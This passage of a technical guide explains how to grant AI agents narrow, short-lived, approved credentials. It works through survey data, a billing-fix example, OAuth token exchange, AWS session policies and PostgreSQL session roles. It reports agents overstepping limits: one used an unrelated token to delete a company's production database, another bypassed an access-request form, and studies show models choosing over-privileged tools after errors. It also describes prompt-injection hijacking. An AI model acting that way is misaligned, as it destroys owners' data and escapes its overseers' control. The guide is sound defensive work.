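# Granting AI agents privileges per session: just-in-time access, step-up authentication and quorum approval

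## Why agents are given access for one session at a time

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. It can read files, run commands and send requests to other services, so it can send an email that a chatbot could only draft. To act on a protected service, the agent needs a credential, which is data such as a key, token or certificate that proves its holder may act. Every credential has a scope, the set of operations and resources it permits, which can range from reading one log file to full access to a company's cloud account.

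Suppose a company's billing system charges some customers twice, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent reads the logs, edits the code and runs a migration (a script that alters the structure or contents of a database) on the production database, the live one that holds real customers' records. This is a session, meaning one run of an agent on one task, with a start, an end and a named person or team responsible. Its steps need different permissions. Reading logs requires only read access, and the engineer can reverse a bad code edit, but a bad migration can delete payment records with a single command.

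Authentication establishes who is asking for access, and authorization determines what that party may do. People easily confuse the two because a successful sign-in feels like permission. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala illustrates the difference with a hypothetical employee who asks an assistant to get her view access to a dashboard. Her sign-in establishes who she is and her request states what she wants, but neither determines what the assistant may do on her behalf. Lending the assistant a shared administrator account is a quick way to make the demonstration work, but it also lets the assistant change anyone's permissions.

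### Standing access and its older remedies

That administrator account is an example of standing access, which is permission that exists whether or not a task currently needs it. Standing access tends to build up unplanned. For example, an engineer might get access to the production database for one night's repair and still have it after the repair is done. Help Net Security's *1Password targets standing privileges with new access management capabilities* describes this accumulation across employees, service accounts (accounts that belong to software) and cloud roles, and adds that agents can inherit the accumulated access from whoever deploys them.

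Administrators have worked on the problem for decades. On Unix machines, the sudo command lets a permitted user run a single command with an administrator's rights, usually after retyping a password. Privileged access management products guard powerful accounts by keeping passwords in a vault, raising a person's rights for a limited time and recording the session. Cloud providers issue credentials that expire after minutes or hours. These are all forms of just-in-time access, which grants permission when a task needs it and removes it when the task or a time limit ends.

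Adoption of just-in-time access is low. CyberArk, which sells privileged access management, surveyed 500 US practitioners and found that only 1% had fully implemented a modern just-in-time model, while 91% said at least half of their privileged access was always on. Those answers cover people as well as machines. Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), also from a vendor in this market, is more relevant to agents because it asked 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries about agents and other machine accounts together. Long-lived credentials were the most common way of granting access, at 35%, compared with 17% for just-in-time authorization and 8% for ephemeral access. One organisation in ten did not know how it granted access.

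The password-manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 US employees, half of them developers, and found that 40% of the developers gave agents access that nobody revokes when the task is done (Atwell, 2026, *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*). In a later Delinea survey, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ends (Help Net Security, 2026, *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*).

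All of these companies sell the remedy, and their respondents described their own employers. The questions differ too much for anyone to average the answers. Standing access for agents is certainly common and may well be the most common arrangement, but none of these surveys measured it by counting live credentials.

Standing access persists even among people who know its risks. In Delinea's report, 73% of respondents agreed that standing access for machine accounts and agents increases risk, but 74% called it necessary to meet uptime expectations. Their concern about uptime has some basis, since 38% of 1Password's respondents had seen outages or delays from credential problems, such as a key that expired while something still depended on it.

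### What an agent changes

A nightly backup script with too much access is dangerous mainly if someone steals its key or its author made a mistake, because otherwise it does the same thing every night. An agent's actions depend on what its model produces at run time, so nobody can list them beforehand by reading the code, and the agent may take dozens of steps before a person looks. Human review is also becoming less common. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work.

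Agents also run under identities that are not their own. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, found that 43% of organisations relied on shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. The vendor Aembit paid for the survey and helped write it. If the billing agent ran under the engineer's identity, it would hold every permission the engineer has gathered over the years, including those for systems unrelated to billing, and the log would record its actions under the engineer's name.

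An agent differs most from ordinary automation in that it reads untrusted text and may act on it. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. Prompt injection exploits this by using text in that material to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. For instance, the billing logs may contain whatever a customer typed into an address field. If a customer typed an instruction to copy the payments table to an outside server, the agent might carry it out.

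Security engineers have long called this pattern the confused deputy, in which another party steers a trusted program into using its privileges on that party's behalf. The customer who typed the instruction has no rights over the payments table, but the agent does, so the database receives a valid request with a valid credential and authentication succeeds at every step.

In 1Password's survey, 47% of developers agreed that an agent of theirs had taken an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content. That figure is uncertain because it is self-reported and developers cannot always tell an injected instruction from an ordinary mistake. The company's own tests are perhaps more informative. Atwell quotes Jason Meller, the company's security strategist, as saying that models in those tests recognised phishing almost perfectly, but that recognising it did not make an agent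 stop in the middle of a task.

### Three ways that access goes wrong

The first danger is a stolen credential. A thief can copy a key from a laptop, a code repository or a chat message and use it from somewhere else, without needing the agent. 1Password cites Verizon's 2026 breach report as finding credential abuse in 39% of breaches. Keys also often stay valid for a long time. According to SANS, the security training institute, 59% of organisations replace fewer than half of their machine credentials each quarter. Agents give thieves more places to steal keys from. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Organizations Now Use AI Agents for Sensitive Security Tasks* reports a survey by the vendor Semperis in which 92% of organisations had AI on at least some machines with access to SSH and encryption keys (SSH is the usual protocol for logging in to servers remotely).

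An attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection without stealing its credential. The agent still holds the credential legitimately, in a session that a real person started, but the injected instructions redirect it to another purpose.

An agent can also exceed its task when no attacker is involved. Vuppala's team saw this while testing an assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly within seconds. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases of agents causing damage without an attacker.

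Surveys suggest that many organisations have seen AI agents overreach, though they rarely separate agents that were hijacked from those that exceeded their scope unprompted. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the research firm EMA. In Delinea's survey (2026), 87% of organisations had seen an AI tool reach sensitive data beyond its scope in the past year. Help Net Security notes that fewer than one in five of Delinea's respondents detected the latest such case as it happened, and many took a day or longer. People who revoke access only when they notice a problem will therefore usually act late.

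### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, Jer Crane's small company, which sells booking and payment software to car-rental firms. Crane published the company's account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, on a routine task in staging, the test copy of the system. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it searched for another credential, found a token in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send the hosting provider, Railway, one command to delete a storage volume. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held production data and backups, and both were lost. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers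 rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it had authority over everything in the account. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own account, agrees that a long-lived token with the broadest access Railway offers was on the user's machine, and that the interface deleted data immediately. It also reports that Railway has since recovered the data, which Crane did not yet know when he wrote, and that deletions through the interface can now be reversed for 48 hours.

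Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The tokens he lists restrict where the holder may act, and he mentions permissions by kind of action only for a separate scheme for outside apps, so a token limited to the production project might still have been able to delete the production volume.

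Crane puts much weight on the agent's written "confession", which lists the rules it broke. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, since a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation. The command and the token are better evidence, as is one of the rules the agent repeated. That rule forbids destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user requests them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule didn't cover it. Written rules can miss the case that matters, and even a complete rule doesn't reduce what the credential allows the agent to do.

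### What each control reduces

Four controls can help prevent this kind of damage. Expiry makes a credential stop working after a set time, and narrow scope limits what it permits. A second factor requires a person to confirm a risky action with something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a security key. A quorum requires several named people to approve the action.

| | Stolen credential | Hijacked agent | Agent exceeding its task |
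|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Strong once the time limit passes | Little during the session | Little during the session; leaves fewer old keys to find |
| Narrow scope | Caps what the thief can do | Caps the damage | Caps the damage |
| Second factor before a risky action | Strong, if the thief lacks the factor | Good, if the person sees the real action | Good, if the person sees the real action |
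| Quorum | Guards against one compromised approver | Guards against one deceived approver | Guards against one careless approver |

Expiry is most useful against theft. A key that is copied on Monday and expires that day can't be used on Tuesday. Expiry would also have helped indirectly at PocketOS. If the token had expired when the domain work ended, the agent's search would have found a token that no longer worked.

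A short credential lifetime does very little to stop an agent that has already gone wrong during a session. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a fifteen-minute credential leaves time for a hundred such deletions. A one-minute credential would still leave time for six, and would probably break the migration the agent was meant to run.

Limits on which commands an agent can run still protect a system during a short session, provided that something outside the agent enforces them. *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes a demonstration built by the identity vendor Okta, in which an agent investigated a production server under a short-lived certificate and a sudo policy on the server fixed which commands it could run. In testing, the model reliably refused to read the file of password hashes, an obviously improper request. When asked to analyse a map of a process's memory,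 which sounds like normal forensic work, it agreed after a few attempts, but the policy blocked the command. Although this is a vendor's account of its own product in a single set-up, the mechanism does not depend on the model's judgment, so it should hold against both injected text and honest mistakes.

Limiting an agent's scope does not remove the risk when its task requires a dangerous permission. The billing agent needs the right to alter payment records to run its migration, and an injected instruction can make the agent misuse that right. The remaining defence is then a person who sees the particular command and can refuse it. The engineer must provide the second factor at the migration itself, because confirmation at the start of the session does not cover what the agent reads afterwards. A quorum adds a check on that engineer, but the migration has to wait for someone else to approve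 it.

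## Deciding what a session may do and which actions need approval

Before the billing agent starts, the engineer who assigned the task should list every operation the fix needs, each as a verb and a named resource. Anything not on the list stays forbidden. "Access to the billing system" is too vague for any service to enforce, whereas "read the billing service's logs from the past 14 days" translates directly into a permission. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the task, so that an agent sent to fix a failing test does not also get write access to the pipeline, the automated system that builds and deploys the code.

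The engineer then rates each operation on four properties. Reversibility depends on how much loss would remain after every available repair. Reach is the number of people, records or systems affected, and value is the money the operation can move or destroy. Sensitivity is the harm that would follow if the data leaked.

Reversibility is the easiest of these to misjudge, because operations with the same name can differ in how fully they can be undone. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) gives the example of purchasing, where a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract leave very different losses. Reversibility also depends on the surrounding system, as PocketOS found when it lost its backups along with its database.

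An action's worst rating should decide the outcome, because an average can hide it. For example, reading the entire payments table changes nothing in the database, but nobody can recall a copy once it has left the company.

Each operation then gets one of four outcomes. "Allow" means it runs without anyone's approval, and "refuse" means it does not run in this session. Step-up requires fresh or stronger authentication from one responsible person just before the action. A quorum, often written k-of-n, requires at least k of n named approvers to agree. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether limits on authority survive when agents delegate to one another, uses only three verdicts: allow, require confirmation and deny. Splitting confirmation into step-up and quorum reserves the quorum for actions whose potential losses are too large for one person to approve alone.

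### The billing fix, operation by operation

| Operation and resource | Can someone undo it? | Reach, value and sensitivity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the billing service's logs, last 14 days | Nothing changes, but a leak is permanent | Some customers' names and addresses | Allow, read-only |
| Edit code on a new branch of the billing repository | Yes, by discarding the branch | None until someone merges it | Allow, without the right to merge or deploy |
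| Run tests on a database of invented customers | Yes, by rebuilding the database | None, if the test system cannot reach production | Allow |
| Run the migration on the production payments table | Partly, from a backup, but newer payments would be missing | Every customer's payment records | Step-up if it only adds a column; quorum if it changes or deletes records |
| Delete production backups | No | Every customer, and the means of undoing the migration | Refuse |

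The migration gets two possible outcomes because "run a migration" covers very different commands. Adding an empty column to the payments table is usually easy to reverse. A fix for double billing may well need to delete the duplicate charges, which is harder to reverse because a mistake in the matching rule would also delete genuine payments. A person or software outside the agent has to read the script itself to know which case applies, because the agent's summary is not enough.

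The ratings also depend on each other. The migration can be partly reversed only while the backups exist, so giving the agent permission to delete them would also make the migration more dangerous. If the company needs to delete old backups, it should do so in a separate session with its own approvers.

The "allow" for the test run is justified only if the test system is isolated. If a file in the test environment contains a production key, an agent working there can use it to access production.

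### How much to grant at once

One large grant or many small ones can cover the same list of operations. With a single grant per session, the agent receives every permission at the start and keeps them all until the task ends. This is simple and rarely interrupts the work, but an instruction injected into the logs could make the agent alter payment records hours before anyone expected a migration.

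Privileges can be granted separately for each stage of a task. The agent can only read logs while it investigates. It gets write access to its branch when it starts the repair, and access to the payments table after the tests pass. This prevents it from accessing the table for most of the session. However, injected text that it read during the investigation may still be in its context when the migration stage begins, and could lead it to misuse any command within that stage's scope.

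A per-action grant permits only one command, such as the reviewed migration script. This limits the risk mostly to that command and the approver's mistakes. However, an agent may call its tools hundreds of times in a session, so granting permission per action can require many decisions.

Software can make most of those decisions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that a system should authorise each tool call when it happens, rather than rely on broad trust given at the start. For the billing fix, the system could sensibly grant log and code access by stage, check every call automatically against the stage's scope, and ask people to approve only the migration.

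Agents that split their work among helpers need even smaller grants. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a single policy for the whole task cannot give two agents different authority. Under such a policy, a helper that only reads documentation would receive the same database rights as the agent that runs the migration.

### Why scope is hard to predict

All of this assumes that the engineer knows what the task will need, but often nobody does. For example, the logs may show that the double charges come from a different service, which retries a payment whenever the first attempt is slow, and whose code is in a repository that isn't on the list. With a narrow grant, the agent has to wait until someone extends it. Granting access to every repository in advance would avoid that delay, but an injected instruction could use the extra authority.

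Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured both errors. He wrote 600 task prompts for a fictional company with six departments, labelled each with the permissions it required, and trained a small language model to predict those permissions from the prompt. He measured how much unneeded authority was removed, giving riskier permissions more weight. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the authority that an agent with every permission would hold. Also limiting it to the permissions predicted for each task raised the figure to 84.4%.

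That gain came with many wrong predictions. In the main comparison, on 100 held-out tasks, Noyan's model denied at least one necessary permission on 21% of tasks and granted at least one unnecessary permission on 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, denied necessary permissions on fewer tasks (11%) but granted unnecessary ones on more (42%). Noyan had set two conditions in advance for a usable system: it must deny necessary permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and keep a precision of at least 0.90. No configuration met both. The 84.4% figure also somewhat overstates the benefit, because his measure counts a permission as removed even when the task needed it.

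*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* describes a benchmark of 120 terminal tasks in which a model must predict which files a task needs to read, write or execute. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports that frontier models on this kind of test left out permissions the work required and also granted unused or sensitive ones. A stricter setting across the board would reduce the excess permissions but worsen the omissions, and a more lenient one would do the opposite.

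### What agents do with spare authority

Unneeded privileges would matter less if agents didn't use them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were ordinary tools and three had more power than the task needed. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel form, which checks and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database and bypass those checks.

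The ordinary tools returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns to retry, try another tool or stop. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient.

Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Over-privileged choices were much more common after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The PocketOS deletion also began with an error.

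Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably lower the over-privileged rate. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models, the rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This makes sense because a request to update an employee's manager is harmless, and the training targets harmful requests.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. Some over-privileged rates changed considerably. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 55.9% to 12.9% and DeepSeek-v3.2's from 31.8% to 18.6%, so the figures depend on the set-up as well as the model. The rerun also revealed a weakness in the original measure. It did not count an agent as over-privileged if the agent tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful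 one, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Kimi K2.5's over-privileged rate was 18.0% on the original measure, but the model used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

Labelling each tool with its level of privilege lowered the original measure by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, however, the labels mainly led the agent to try the other tools before using the powerful one. Labels and instructions to the model are easy to add, but they don't replace enforcement.

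Both studies used simulated tools and scripted errors, so their rates do not predict how often a deployed agent will overreach. The concern still applies to newer models, however. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without showing them privilege labels, and *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises the *FORTIS* result as substantial over-privilege. Powerful tools should therefore be left out of the session, because an agent that meets an error may use any tool it has.

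### Elastic least privilege

If nobody can predict the scope exactly, it can start small and grow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a scheme that works this way, and cites the 544-scenario study in support. The agent always has a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow more within an envelope that its owner sets in advance, while a ceiling rules out certain combinations. Each borrowed permission is a lease that expires, and holding it uses up a budget that refills slowly.

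The price of borrowing depends on what the agent already holds. In their illustration, a read permission has weight 1, a write permission 3 and an administrative permission 9. The cost per minute is

*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

where each *w* is the weight of a borrowed permission and each *h* is a surcharge that grows when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that can change or send things outside. A session with one of these has *s* = 1.5, a session with two has *s* = 3, and the ceiling refuses the last one at any price.

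Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository, where anyone may post text. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing it uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12, because write access gives an agent exposed to untrusted input a channel to the outside. An agent that reads for six minutes and then adds write access for six more uses 93 units, with the surcharge raising the second rate to 14 units a minute. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the outset would use 240. The agent can see these rates while it plans, so it can tell that the more cautious plan uses fewer units.

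The scheme also limits an agent that ignores the prices. In another simulated task, an injected instruction makes the agent try to collect private code and publish it. The agent obtains eight private repositories before the budget stops it, but the ceiling blocks publication. The block still applies after the agent returns the repositories, because the ceiling depends on what the session has already held.

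Under that rule, the billing fix would exceed what one session may do, because its logs contain untrusted text, the payments table is sensitive, and the migration changes production. Either the owner would have to approve a single-use exception, or the session would have to hand the work to a separate session through a trusted step that cleans the input. For example, the agent that read the logs could write the script, and a session that had never seen the logs could run it after a careful human review. This is stricter than most teams would choose by instinct, but it is proportionate to the risk.

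Elastic least privilege remains a proposal. It has been simulated with numbers chosen for illustration, and it leaves open whether agents would respond to the prices. Whether or not they do, an agent with a capacity of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute cannot spend more than 900 units in an hour unless the owner adds credit. But this limit holds only if every route by which the agent can act passes through the service that issues permissions, and a forgotten token in a file, as at PocketOS, bypasses that service. The budget also limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but does not directly limit harm. Because a leak takes seconds, the proposal would put irreversible actions under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

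### Declaring a purpose

Another way to narrow access is to require the agent to state, before it receives a permission, what it is trying to do, which resources it needs and for how long. The billing agent might state that it is fixing duplicate charges under a particular support ticket and needs to read 14 days of logs. A credential broker, the service outside the agent that checks requests and issues credentials, can compare that statement with the ticket. An approver can see what the request is for, and an investigator can later compare the stated purpose with what the agent did.

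Services do not enforce purposes. A database can permit reading or updating a table, but it has no permission for "fix duplicate charges". Companies also use different terms for ordinary permissions. GitHub's repository roles are read, triage, write, maintain and admin, while Amazon's cloud platform groups actions into list, read, tagging, write and permissions management. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Identity and Access Management* (2025) proposes an identity framework for agents, arguing that existing protocols assume static applications and human users. Each declared purpose must still be translated into the terms of every service involved, and that translation is another prediction of scope, subject to the errors that Noyan measured.

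OAuth, the protocol people commonly use to let one application act on their account in another, can permit much more than the user asked for. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues observe in *PAuth* that it authorises transfers as a type of operation, even if the user only asked to send $100 to Bob. In their design, submitting a task in ordinary language authorises only the operations that the task implies. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) sets out a test for this approach. The testers replay a correct run and then change the amount or the recipient, call a tool the task never required, or skip a condition that guards a payment. The system must reject every such call. It must also block tasks that leave a detail to be looked up later, unless the agent fills in the detail before submitting the task.

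A hijacked agent can lie about its task. It can declare that it is fixing duplicate charges and then copy the payments table to an outside server, so a declaration can't be treated as evidence of what the agent intends. Noyan concedes a related weakness in his own system, which grants too much access if an attacker can alter the task description.

An agent gains much less by lying about its purpose if the purpose comes from a source it cannot change. The broker can record the engineer's request before the agent reads any logs, and check later declarations against it. One of the defences in *MasDrift* judges every call against a policy made from the user's original request. Another passes the policy along when one agent delegates to another, and lets each agent narrow it but never widen it. A hijacked billing agent could still claim to be fixing duplicate charges, but it would get only the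 permissions already allowed for that fix.

A false purpose can also reveal an attack. In the simulated theft of private code, the owner sees a request for 22 private repositories from an agent whose task is to summarise public issues. Declarations can't reveal harm that fits the true purpose, such as a migration that is part of the billing fix but deletes the wrong payments, so that case needs the quorum in the table.

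### When the agent says that the user asked

Agents also make claims about what people want or have agreed to. The billing agent's message may state that the engineer has already agreed to the deletion, or that the finance director wants it done tonight. The agent may be repeating text from a log or may have misread a remark, as Vuppala's assistant did when a tester mentioned a deadline. The approver cannot tell from the message which of these happened.

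Such a claim must therefore never lower the level of approval required. It may raise that level, because a mistaken report of unusual risk causes only a short delay. If the engineer did ask for the deletion, she can confirm it through a channel the agent does not control.

In Mohammadi's design, a trusted registry, not the agent, rates the risk of each action based on the tool, the service it calls and the form of the request. An agent can propose a non-refundable transfer but cannot label it refundable. If the registry does not recognise an action, it assigns the highest-risk matching class. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa likewise want approvers to see facts that the issuing service holds, such as the task and the permissions requested, instead of the agent's account.

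### Limits on totals

Rating actions one at a time misses harm that builds up. Suppose the billing agent may refund up to $200 without approval. Each refund is reasonable, but 4,000 refunds of $200 total $800,000. A cumulative limit caps the number of actions and their total value within a period, for example 100 refunds and $5,000 in any 24 hours. Reading also needs a limit, because an agent that may look up one customer's record at a time could otherwise copy every customer's record.

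Mohammadi simulated the problem with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company's exposure limit was $250,000 per trading day. When a price alert made buying attractive to all of them at once, checks on individual orders approved every purchase. Exposure exceeded the limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the limit. A shared running total kept every run within the limit.

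The total has to cover all the agents and sessions that act for the same owner, or an agent could reset it by starting a new session. It also has to count the value of actions, not just their number. When Mohammadi simulated an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, checks on individual orders let all of it through, while the running total let through $459,000. The system must reserve the amount before the action runs. An alternative that stopped the agents once losses reached the limit let losses reach 2.2 times the limit when they were reported late.

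These limits also block legitimate work. In the simulation, a budget equal to the company's tolerance let through all the routine orders but only 14% of the burst, and some of the refused orders may have been legitimate. An action over the limit should therefore go to step-up authentication or quorum approval. Mohammadi records such approvals as separate exceptions, so that approving one large purchase does not raise the limit for later ones.

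The harder problem is assigning the right value to each action. Mohammadi's running total bounds expected losses, but real losses can be higher if someone misclassifies an action or if many actions fail for the same reason. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved gaps in agent authorisation. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) examines how separately authorised actions can together break a wider policy, and finds that none of the defences it surveyed compares two runs made for the same purpose. It judged those defences from their published designs without running them. A company can cap the billing agent's refunds today because they add up in dollars, but it would have trouble writing a similar cap for what the agent could piece together from several permitted reads.

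## Issuing a short-lived credential

A list of permitted operations limits an agent only if each service can check requests against it, and the credential makes that check possible. In the billing fix, the agent first needs to read 14 days of logs, and the broker can grant that access in six steps.

1. The engineer signs in and starts a session for the support ticket. A launcher, which is ordinary software outside the agent, starts the agent in a fresh container (an isolated environment for one program). It also sends the broker the engineer's name, the ticket and the list of permitted operations.
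2. The agent's runtime proves its identity to the broker. The runtime is the conventional program around the language model, which passes text to the model and carries out the tool calls that come back.
3. The broker checks the user, the agent, the task and the policy. The engineer must have the right to read these logs herself, the agent must be the one that the launcher started, the ticket must still be open, and no company rule, such as a freeze on production access, may forbid the request. The broker should fail closed, meaning that it refuses if it cannot complete a check.
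4. The broker issues a credential that works only at the log service, only for reading, and only for 15 minutes.
5. The log service verifies the credential on every request. It checks who issued it, whether it names this service as the recipient, whether it has expired, and whether its scope covers the request.
6. The credential expires. If the agent still needs the logs, its runtime asks again and the broker repeats its checks, with or without a person's involvement.

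These steps mostly reuse standards that companies already apply to ordinary software. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to combine them for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its authors work at companies that include AWS, OpenAI and Okta. They posted the first version in March 2026 and revised it in July. The IETF's working group on software identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with one of its own, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group has committed to working on the text but may still change it, so a company should treat it as informed advice and not as a finished standard.

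### How an agent gets its first credential

In the second step, the agent needs a credential to prove its identity, but it has just started and has none. This is known as the bootstrap problem. Storing a password in the agent's container would solve it, but would create another long-lived secret that a thief or an agent straying beyond its task could find.

It is better for the platform that started the agent to confirm the agent's identity. SPIFFE, a widely used standard for identifying software, works this way. Typically, the runtime contacts an identity service on its own machine without presenting a secret. The service uses the operating system to identify the calling process, then checks details such as its container image and user account against a register. If they match, it issues a short-lived identity credential. The service has already proved which machine it runs on, using evidence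 signed by the cloud provider or a security chip. The proof of identity therefore depends on a platform that the company already trusts to run its software.

The credential contains an identifier such as `spiffe://corp.example/agents/billing-fix`. The first part names the organisation that vouches for the program, and the rest names the program. In one common format, the main fields are `sub` for this identifier, `aud` for the party that should accept the credential, and `exp` for its expiry time. Kasselman and colleagues add that riskier deployments may require several independent pieces of evidence before the platform issues or renews a credential.

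This identity credential should carry no authority to act. The broker accepts it as proof of who is asking, but the log service and the database give it no permissions. A thief who copies it after the session has ended gains no access, because the broker finds no open task. If an administrator gives the identity direct rights to a database, the agent has standing access that renews itself, and this protection no longer holds.

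Identity checks can't detect a hijacked agent, because it still runs in the same container under the same account. Two sessions started from one image may also receive the same identifier, so the broker needs the launcher's record of which session belongs to which ticket.

### Naming the user and the agent

The broker can now issue a credential for the logs. OAuth's standard procedure for this is token exchange, defined in IETF RFC 8693. The runtime sends one or two existing tokens to an authorization server, the part of the broker that issues OAuth tokens, and receives a new token for a particular purpose.

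| Field in the request | Content for the billing logs |
|---|---|
| `subject_token` | The engineer's token, which shows whose authority the agent will use |
| `actor_token` | The agent's identity credential, which shows who will use it |
| `audience` | The log service |
| `scope` | `logs:read` |

The new token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "engineer-17",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://corp.example/agents/billing-fix" },
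  "aud": "billing-logs",
  "scope": "logs:read",
  "exp": "15 minutes after issue"
}
```

(A real token gives the expiry as a number of seconds.) The `act` field, short for actor, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Without it, the token would name only the engineer, as happens at the companies that let agents run under a person's identity. With both names, the log service can deny the agent actions it would allow the engineer, and the log records who did what. Kasselman and colleagues instead put the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, and require services to take both into account.

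Token exchange doesn't guarantee that the new token has narrow permissions. The standard leaves them up to the server's configuration, so a careless configuration can produce a token that allows everything the engineer is allowed to do.

A scope such as `logs:read` is also a crude label, with no room for "the past 14 days" or "$100 to Bob". Rich Authorization Requests, RFC 9396, adds a structured field for such details:

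```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "billing_log_access",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "billing-service",
  "max_age_days": 14
}]
```

Only `type` is required. The standard suggests common fields such as `actions` and `identifier`, and the designers of each service can define others, as with `max_age_days` here. An authorization server must refuse a type it doesn't recognise. The log service has to read `max_age_days` and reject requests for older logs, because the field has no effect without that check.

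### Cloud credentials and database accounts

Many services do not accept a company's OAuth tokens and need a credential of their own kind. On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, a program gets temporary credentials by assuming a role, which is a named set of permissions. The broker can attach a session policy to that request, and the resulting credential permits only what both the role and the session policy allow. For the billing logs, the main fields would be:

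| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `RoleArn` | The role for billing agents |
| `RoleSessionName` | `ticket-4821-read-logs` |
| `DurationSeconds` | `900` |
| `Policy` | Allow `logs:FilterLogEvents` on the billing service's logs |

A session policy can only restrict the role's permissions. If the role can read every log in the company, the policy can limit a session to the billing logs, but it cannot add the right to delete them. The broker must be the only party able to assume the role, because an agent that could assume it directly could leave out the policy.

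Cloud permissions also can't restrict every detail of an action. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that opens a port in a firewall. AWS can restrict the credential to that kind of change on that one firewall, but may be unable to restrict which port the agent opens. He and Yu put a proxy, a program that every request must pass through, in front of the cloud service to check the details that the credential can't restrict.

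For databases, the broker can create an account for one session and delete it afterwards. It holds an administrative login for this purpose, which the agent never sees. If the billing migration has to delete duplicate charges, the broker might run the following on PostgreSQL, a common database system:

```
CREATE ROLE agent_4821 LOGIN PASSWORD '(random)'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-10-07 15:15';
GRANT SELECT, DELETE ON payments TO agent_4821;
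```

The database log then records every command under `agent_4821`, so an investigator can trace a deletion to its session. The `VALID UNTIL` date only blocks new logins with that password. It doesn't close existing connections or remove the account, so the broker has to do both.

The grant is also much broader than the task. `DELETE ON payments` covers genuine payments as well as duplicates. Adding a column requires even broader access, because PostgreSQL lets only a table's owner alter its structure, and an owner can also delete the whole table. For a migration, it is therefore safer for the broker to run the reviewed script under its own login than to give the agent an account.

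### How much time a thief gets

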